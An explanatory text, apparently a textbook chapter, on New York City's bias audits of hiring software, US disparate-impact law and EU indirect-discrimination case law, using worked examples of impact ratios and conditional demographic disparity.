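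An auditor can combine a short list of groups with a search for unexpected subgroups. The search can use one part of the data to propose subgroups and another part to test them, as the researchers did with the student-grant data. The auditor can collect extra data in advance for the groups on the list. Estimating a selection rate to within 5 points takes about 370 people per group, or 3,700 for ten groups. Doing this for all 1,260 subgroups in the earlier table would take more than 460,000 people.

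## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City specifies which groups auditors must compare, and how to compare them, when they test hiring software under Local Law 144. The 2021 law bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

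The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion, for example by scoring CVs. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. It published drafts in September and December 2022 and held a public hearing on each (DCWP, 2023). Enforcement began in July 2023.

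### The categories and the impact ratio

*The Rules of the City of New York* require bias audits to include separate calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The categories are the ones employers use to report on their workforce to the federal government. They consist of two sex categories and seven racial or ethnic categories: Hispanic or Latino and, for everyone else, white, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. With the 14 combinations, a full audit has 23 categories.

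In the audits, a Black woman who is also Hispanic counts only as Hispanic, so the figures for Black women leave her out. Non-binary applicants and people of Middle Eastern descent have no categories of their own.

The auditor calculates each category's selection rate and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most-selected category

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so men have an impact ratio of 1 and women have an impact ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

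Auditors usually judge this ratio by the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example are exactly at the limit, and selecting one fewer woman would put them below it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio alone can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

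The ratio is easy to misread when a tool selects nearly everyone. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass a first screening, the women's ratio is 0.84, although the tool rejects women four times as often as men. When being selected is bad for the applicant, the ratio makes the group that is harmed less look worse off. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of a tool that detects plagiarism in coding tests. If such a tool flagged 10% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants, the ratio would be 1 for Black applicants and 0.5 for white applicants.

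### What the law leaves out

The audits do not cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of the public comments on the rules, which found that industry lobbying had contributed to this narrow focus. The omission of age is striking because the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that software could have shown equal selection rates for every race and sex.

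The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers, explains that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP passes complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

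An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. Publishing could supply evidence for a discrimination claim, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit can cost much more.

### Which employers publish

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

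These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

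The published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

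Gerchick and colleagues made a larger collection of 44 reports containing 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a report. Over about 18 months, the researchers searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, used search engines, and compared their list with those of other researchers. Finding one audit on an auditor's website often led them to others. Some organisations had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers saved copies as they went.

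### How often the ratios fall below 0.8

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 reports and reported that 96% were above 0.8. They also wrote that nine were below 0.8, which would be only 2.3%. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied.

The two results are compatible, because one is about individual ratios and the other is about whole audits. If 4% of all ratios were low and the low ones were spread at random, about 60% of audits with 23 ratios each would contain at least one. A low ratio somewhere in an audit is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially when it concerns a small category, which could easily rank highest or lowest by chance.

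Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both combined. They found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of these breakdowns, but in none of those by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a ratio below 0.8, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest of these showed no clear pattern.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rules require auditors to exclude them from the calculation and state how many there were. Auditors may not infer the missing information, for example from surnames. This avoids the errors of methods like BISG, but the audit covers only applicants who answered the questions about race and sex.

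Suppose a tool assesses 300 men, 300 women and 400 people of unknown sex. It selects 150 of the men, 135 of the women and 180 of the others. The audit reports selection rates of 50% for men and 45% for women, and an impact ratio of 0.90 for women. If the 400 are 200 men and 200 women, the true ratio depends on how many of the 180 selected from that group are women.

| Selected among the 400 | Rate for all men | Rate for all women | Lower impact ratio |
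|---|---|---|---|
| 90 men, 90 women | 48% | 45% | 0.94 (women) |
| 120 men, 60 women | 54% | 39% | 0.72 (women) |
| 60 men, 120 women | 42% | 51% | 0.82 (men) |

In the second row, the tool falls below four-fifths, although the published figure is well above it. This could happen if women who expect discrimination, and who work in fields where they face it, are less willing to state their sex.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move the published ratios. If x people are missing, and a group has n known applicants of whom s were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between:

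s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the missing people belong to this group and that the tool rejected them all. For women in the example, the lower limit is 135 ÷ 700 = 19% and the upper limit is 535 ÷ 700 = 76%. Dividing these by the men's 50% gives impact ratios from 0.39 to 1.53.

The lower limit calculated this way was below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. This is not an estimate of how many tools violate the rule, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. They consider this assumption unrealistic too, since people who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who state it.

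They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of applicants with missing data. That would help when the rate is unusual, but it would not have exposed the problem in the example, where the tool selected 45% of the people of unknown sex and 47.5% of the others.

### Categories below 2%

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must explain why and give the category's size and selection rate, so readers can still calculate the ratio.

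The city's example audit has 2,571 applicants, so the limit for the exception is 51 people. The 41 Native American and Alaska Native applicants (24 men and 17 women) fall below it, as do the 32 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. The Native American and Alaska Native women also have the only impact ratio below 0.8, so an auditor who used the exception to exclude them would report no ratio that low. The tool selected seven of the 17 women, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.79.

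The exception is reasonable in this case, because with one more woman selected the ratio would have been 0.90. But the limit, like Kearns and colleagues' subgroup criterion, depends on a category's share of the data, not its size. In the city's second example, the auditor has to include the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women because they make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants. Two of the four scored high, for a ratio of 0.67, and a third high score would have raised it to 1. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,999 people.

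Wright and colleagues found that employers had used the exception to omit 20% of impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

Leaving out a small category can also change the ratios of the others. If a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white men and 42% of Black men, the ratio for Black men is 0.70 when the small group counts as the most-selected category and 0.84 when it doesn't. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that seems to have ignored small groups when choosing the comparison group. They also found that 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition, so the auditors must have compared groups with something other than the highest rate.

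### Whose decisions the audit measures

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer decide what score is high enough. For these tools, the rules replace the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers do not normally set their threshold at the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, giving an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16% = 0.25.

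Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. For example, ten employers might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 40% of both groups, and the tenth selects 40% of men and 20% of women. In the combined data, the selection rate is 38% for women and 40% for men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can publish that ratio although its own is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. Several employers that used HireVue's tools had published partly identical results.

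Auditors may use test data if there is too little historical data, and the city sets no requirements for the test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the ratios contained no information about how the tool treats real people.

### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law during its first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, Hoodline (2026) reports. Applicants who do not know that software assessed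 them are unlikely to complain about a missing audit.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so the review is weak evidence about employers that publish nothing. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI performs such audits, report the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

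The agency's approach may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October 2026 Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. However, enforcement still seemed quiet in August, when *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warned employers not to mistake that quiet for low risk. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the audits.

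### The case for the law

Local Law 144 requires a comparison that treats Black women as a group, which the district court in the General Motors case refused to allow. Suppose the employer that selected 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women had equal numbers of applicants from each group. The impact ratio would be 0.82 for women and 0.82 for Black applicants, so the employer would pass the four-fifths rule for both sex and race. The ratio for Black women would be 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If the employer had to publish only the first two ratios, it could disclose everything required and still look fair.

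The law has also made previously private information public, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge even though they criticize the law. Neither they nor Gerchick and colleagues could have documented the missing data and made-up scores without the published reports. But few job seekers benefit directly. The students often failed to find a report within half an hour, and none of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

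Cunningham and Witt report that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires notices to applicants but no bias audits, although courts may take voluntary testing into account. New York City's law is weaker than the Illinois one because it does not require any particular result, but an applicant in Illinois who suspects discrimination may have no published figures to start from.

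Gerchick and colleagues propose keeping the audits and requiring employers to register them with the city in a public database before using a tool. The database would preserve old versions. This would make reports easy to find and prevent employers from quietly replacing them. It would not reveal employers that wrongly decide the law does not apply to them, unless the city also checked companies with no audit on file.

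## What US and EU law ask that a fairness statistic does not answer

New York City requires employers to publish impact ratios, but other laws determine whether a low ratio is discrimination. Under those laws, the answer depends first on the gap between groups, then on what caused it, what reason the employer had and what else the employer could have done.

Suppose an insurance company with offices in Ohio and Belgium uses a model to choose whom to interview for claims-handling jobs. The model does not use sex as an input, but it lowers the score of anyone who has spent a year or more out of work. (The figures are invented.)

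| Invited to interview | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 387 of 900 (43%) | 215 of 500 (43%) |
| Career gap | 13 of 100 (13%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |
| All applicants | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |

The impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. The company explains that people with career gaps resign within a year more often than others, and that training a replacement is expensive.

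### The three steps of a US disparate-impact case

The US Supreme Court created the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. About 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school. White employees who had got these jobs before the requirements were introduced did the work well without meeting either one. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids rules that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless they relate to job performance.

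In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win, and in 1991 Congress partly reversed that decision and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article in a University of Miami law journal, describes the three steps a case now follows.

First, the applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The insurer's ratio is below the four-fifths guideline, and chance would almost never produce a gap of 12 percentage points among 2,000 people. The table also suggests that the use of work history causes the gap, since men and women with the same work history have the same chance of an interview. In a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, the applicants may not be able to identify one feature as the cause. The 1991 Act lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if they prove that its elements cannot be separated.

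The insurer could not defend itself by balancing the figures at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed the Black candidates who had failed to sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had excluded them from promotion. A system can therefore satisfy demographic parity in its final decisions and still contain an unlawful step.

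Second, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". None of the group fairness criteria measures this. Predictive accuracy comes closer, but it depends on the outcome label. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in 2016 that models might pass this step too easily, because a model trained to predict resignations necessarily uses features that correlate with them. Pauline Kim, a law professor, replied in 2017 that correlation alone should not be enough and that employers should have to show that the model's data and predictions are sound. The insurer's records, for example, cover only people it hired. If it seldom hired anyone with a career gap, it has little evidence of how long such people stay.

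Third, the applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it. Suppose the insurer has these options, each of which leads to 680 interviews.

| Option | Men invited | Women invited | Impact ratio | Invited applicants expected to stay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 40% | 28% | 0.70 | 82% |
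| Skills test instead of career gaps | 36% | 32% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Current model with a lower threshold for women | 34% | 34% | 1.00 | 80% |

Fairness measurements are most useful at this step. Emily Black, Kim and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that developers can usually find several models with about the same accuracy but different disparities, so they should have to search for those with smaller disparities. But an alternative that looks better on old data may do worse with new applicants, as Amsterdam's pilot showed. A court also cannot determine from the measurements whether a difference of one percentage point in retention makes the skills test less effective than the current model.

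### When the correction is itself discrimination

The insurer could close the gap completely with the third option, the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed. US employment law appears to forbid this. The 1991 Act bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming" in the 1980s, when public employment services reported applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group. Two people with the same answers could therefore receive different scores.

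A court would first have to decide whether a model's score is an employment-related test. If it is, the wording of the ban describes the threshold method almost exactly. The ban does not mention age, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that federal age discrimination law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. The same method may therefore be lawful for one attribute and unlawful for another.

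An employer can discriminate by reacting to a disparity, even if it treats everyone's score alike. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams for promotion in its fire department. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed, and all ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were white. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic colleague sued.

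In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the exam results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could have defended only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, far below 0.8, but the Court held that these were not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparity.

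One proposed alternative was to give the oral exam more weight. The Court found no evidence that the new weights would have been equally valid. It added that changing them after the exam could well have violated the ban on altering test results. An employer that retrains its model with new weights after seeing who would be rejected is in a similar position.

The Court also said, however, that Title VII does not stop an employer, before giving a test, from considering how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Kim concluded in 2017 that employers may audit their models and revise them for future applicants. On this reading, the insurer may switch to the skills test next year, since it would apply the same rule to everyone and take nothing from anyone who has already passed. Reweighting the training data or adding a constraint is harder to classify, because the finished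 model may treat men and women with the same features alike even though the developer used information about sex to build it.

### The dispute over disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The EEOC, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, then decided to stop investigating such complaints. Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

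In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed parts of its regulations under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by recipients of federal money. Unlike Title VII, Title VI has no section on disparate impact, and the department concluded that it covers only intentional discrimination. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule for schools in July 2026.

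Title VII was more difficult, because Congress had written disparate impact into the statute. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the agency's interpretation was constitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, concludes that the interpretation is unconstitutional.

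The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If employers risk liability whenever that happens, some will choose people by race to keep their numbers even, as New Haven did when it threw out its exam. The Office reasons that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not push private employers into doing it either. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office would read Title VII similarly, treating a disparity as evidence of a hidden intent to discriminate.

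It makes three corrections to the EEOC's approach. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule, are much more demanding, as the insurer's case shows.

| Question | Uniform Guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Is the practice necessary? | The insurer needs a study showing that career gaps predict performance. The documentation alone can have 34 "essential" items. | The insurer only has to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. |
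| What caused the disparity? | The insurer has to look for the component responsible. | The applicants must identify the practice in their first complaint and prove that it caused the disparity. |
| Is there an alternative? | The insurer should look for alternatives as part of its study. | The applicants must prove that the skills test is equally effective, including its cost. If that is reasonably debatable, they lose. |

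The insurer would probably win under the second set of rules, because its explanation is plausible and one point of retention is debatable.

The Office of Legal Counsel has a serious point about incentives. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to quotas. But *Ricci* also supports the other side, because New Haven lost. The law already punishes employers who discard a valid test to improve their figures, and an employer with a well-founded test can keep it whatever the figures are.

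The first correction is the hardest to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, but Duke Power could not justify either kind of requirement. The Office suggests that the case really involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That reading of the facts is possible, but the Supreme Court wrote that good intentions do not make such requirements lawful.

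Under the statute, an employer can lose at the third step of a disparate-impact case because it refused an equally good alternative with less disparity. Yet the Office writes in its opinion that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer that adopts such an alternative for that reason might then be liable for intentional discrimination, even though refusing it could also have made the employer liable.

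Kim and Olatunde Johnson, another law professor, reply in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the statute does not require racial proportionality, that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the Office ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions upholding the standard.

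In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, took a similar position in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They describe disparate impact as a longstanding and constitutional part of the law, and note that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute. This answers the executive order well but is a weaker answer to the constitutional argument, because courts can strike down a statute and the Supreme Court deliberately left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*.

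### What the opinion binds

The Office's opinions guide the executive branch, including the EEOC. They do not bind courts, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers that this opinion does not amend Title VII. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits, and states can enforce their own laws. The Office does not address age discrimination, because age, unlike race, is not a suspect classification under the Constitution. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the opinion as a call to the Supreme Court to "update" *Griggs*.

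But federal agencies can change practice without a court ruling. The EEOC plans to withdraw its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, and its agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, the National Law Review reports. The agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It separately voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports that employers file on the race and sex of their workforce, the law firm Seyfarth writes. New York City's audits use the categories in those reports. If employers stop collecting the data, disparities will be harder to find even where they are still illegal.

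A rule based on intent would change a great deal for machine learning, because a model has no intentions and a developer who trains one to predict resignations may never have thought about women. Four law professors argue that AI may reinforce group inequalities in ways that current doctrine is already poorly equipped to handle, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026).

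### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a large test of these rules. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Dorrian reports in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let most of the disparate-impact claims continue. If disparate impact required a likely intent to discriminate, little of the race claim might remain.

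Four other applicants over 40 joined the case, and each reported submitting hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. In that May 2025 order, Lin let other applicants join the age claim. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

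In June, Lin also allowed claims under California law because Workday may be directly liable for screening applicants on behalf of employers. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, published by the law firm Duane Morris, discusses the ruling. One applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software treats employment gaps and medical leave as signs of illness. The insurer's career-gap rule could therefore lead to a claim of disability discrimination as well as sex discrimination.

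The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of all affected applicants, Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday's reply of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), shows how much has to be settled before anyone can calculate an impact ratio:

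- The applicants challenge three features. Workday says that two different companies built them with different training data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on.
- More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over do not contain it.
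- Applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

The last of these is weaker than it looks, because people who join such a case have usually been rejected everywhere. Their accounts therefore cannot show whether the features change the rate of rejection. That would require comparing all applicants at the two sets of employers. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

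In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law that requires employers using high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The legislature postponed it once, and as of March 2026 it was due to take effect at the end of June 2026. The duty concerns what the employer did to find and prevent discrimination, so a good fairness statistic could be evidence of care but would not settle whether the employer complied.

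### How EU law treats the same model

A Belgian lawyer would first ask whether the insurer's rule discriminates directly. The model does not use sex, but some of the career gaps are maternity leave. EU law treats any less favourable treatment related to pregnancy or maternity leave as direct discrimination, with no need for a male comparator. The insurer could therefore lose a claim by a woman whose gap was maternity leave, without any debate about retention. The table cannot show which women these are, because it puts every kind of gap in the same row.

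For the others, the claim would be indirect discrimination. If the career-gap rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, the insurer must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary.

A court has to choose whom to compare. Among all applicants, the women's rate is 12 percentage points lower than the men's. If the court compared only applicants without a career gap, it would find no difference, but it would exclude the people the rule affects. The claimant does not always have to belong to the disadvantaged group. In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but below two metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice let a shopkeeper who was not Roma rely on the rules against ethnic discrimination, because the measure disadvantaged her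 along with her Roma neighbours.

EU law sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage". *Seymour-Smith* (C-167/97, 1999) concerned a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. Under the American four-fifths guideline, the inquiry would have ended there, because the ratio is above 0.8. The Court of Justice thought that the gap did not look considerable by itself, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it lasted a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority in the House of Lords found that the gap was large and lasting enough, but the House held that the government had justified the rule.

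A claimant may also rely on evidence other than statistics, such as common knowledge that mothers interrupt their careers more often than fathers. Such evidence matters when the employer has the data. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired or why, but that a refusal to disclose anything can help create a presumption of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), a pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell how the employer had calculated their wages. Once female employees showed that women earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could help applicants whom an opaque model has rejected.

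The last stage is justification. Keeping staff is a legitimate aim, but the rule is appropriate only if career gaps really predict resignations, and necessary only if the insurer has no milder way to achieve the aim. The skills test would be strong evidence against the insurer, even with a one-point loss in retention. The insurer could not rely only on the test's price, because the Court held in *Hill and Stapleton* (C-243/95, 1998) that an employer cannot justify sex discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, would require an alternative to be as good as the original on cost too.

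EU law restricts the third option as well. Employers may take positive action for an under-represented sex, but in *Abrahamsson* (C-407/98, 2000) the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man. A lower threshold for women would have much the same effect if a court accepted the scores as a measure of merit. If the score is a poor measure of merit for women, the employer has a better argument for the lower threshold, but also a good reason to replace the model.

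### Accurate statistics that an insurer may not use

A statistic can be correct and still be an unlawful basis for a decision. Women live longer than men on average, and young women have fewer serious car accidents than young men, so European insurers used to charge men and women different prices. A 2004 EU directive required equal premiums but let member states exempt insurers who had accurate data showing that sex mattered to the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exemption.

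In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09, 2011), the Court of Justice declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. It did not dispute the statistics. It reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums and treated men and women as comparable for this purpose, so an exemption with no time limit worked against that aim. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had gone further. She argued that sex is merely a proxy for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure, and that insurers may not use it for convenience, just as they may not use race.

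Suppose young men cost a car insurer €900 a year on average and young women €600, with equal numbers of each. Under a common premium of €750, women pay €150 more than they cost on average and men pay €150 less. This premium is not calibrated by sex, because the same price corresponds to different average costs for men and women. By requiring a common premium, the law makes the insurer give up calibration by sex, which is one fairness criterion.

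The ruling does not ban every feature that correlates with sex. Guidelines from the European Commission allow insurers to use engine size because it affects the risk in its own right, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. The distinction resembles the one between the two lenders in Hardt and colleagues' example, whose data have the same joint distribution. A court has to decide whether engine size causes accidents or stands in for sex, and it cannot do so from the correlation between engine size and sex.

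The ban can also hinder de-biasing. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer avoids overcharging drivers of red cars by including race in its model and subtracting the effect of race on the choice of colour. Two people with the same car would then pay different premiums because of their race. An EU court would probably see this as direct discrimination, however good the purpose.

The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for pensions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The city required women to contribute almost 15% more than men to their pensions because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the city, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man.

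Neither court banned group statistics in general. EU law allows insurers to use age, for instance, because its rules on age discrimination cover employment but not goods and services.

### Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell on automation

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed the EU case law and found no consistent rule for the parts of the test that a programmer would need. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be and whether it is justified, so a developer who hard-codes one definition has not translated the law into software. Wachter and colleagues call the judges' approach "contextual equality" and see its flexibility as a strength because it lets courts respond to new forms of discrimination.

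Wachter and colleagues also warn that an applicant rejected by a model may never learn how it treated other applicants, whereas people often notice when a manager treats them worse than a colleague. Courts will therefore need statistics more often. They propose that developers routinely calculate one measure, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to judges.

The calculation begins with demographic disparity, which is a group's share of the rejected people minus its share of the selected people. Women make up 720 of the insurer's 1,320 rejected applicants and 280 of the 680 it invited:

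54.5% − 41.2% = 13.4 percentage points (after rounding)

The conditional version repeats this within groups of people who are alike in some relevant respect. Amazon, which added the measure to its SageMaker software in 2020, then takes an average weighted by the size of each group:

CDD = Σ (nᵢ ÷ n) × DDᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of applicants in group i, n is the total number and DDᵢ is the disparity within the group. Conditioning on career gaps splits the insurer's applicants into two groups. Women are 35.7% of both the rejected and the invited applicants without a gap, and 83.3% of both the rejected and the invited applicants with one. Each DDᵢ is zero, so the CDD is zero.

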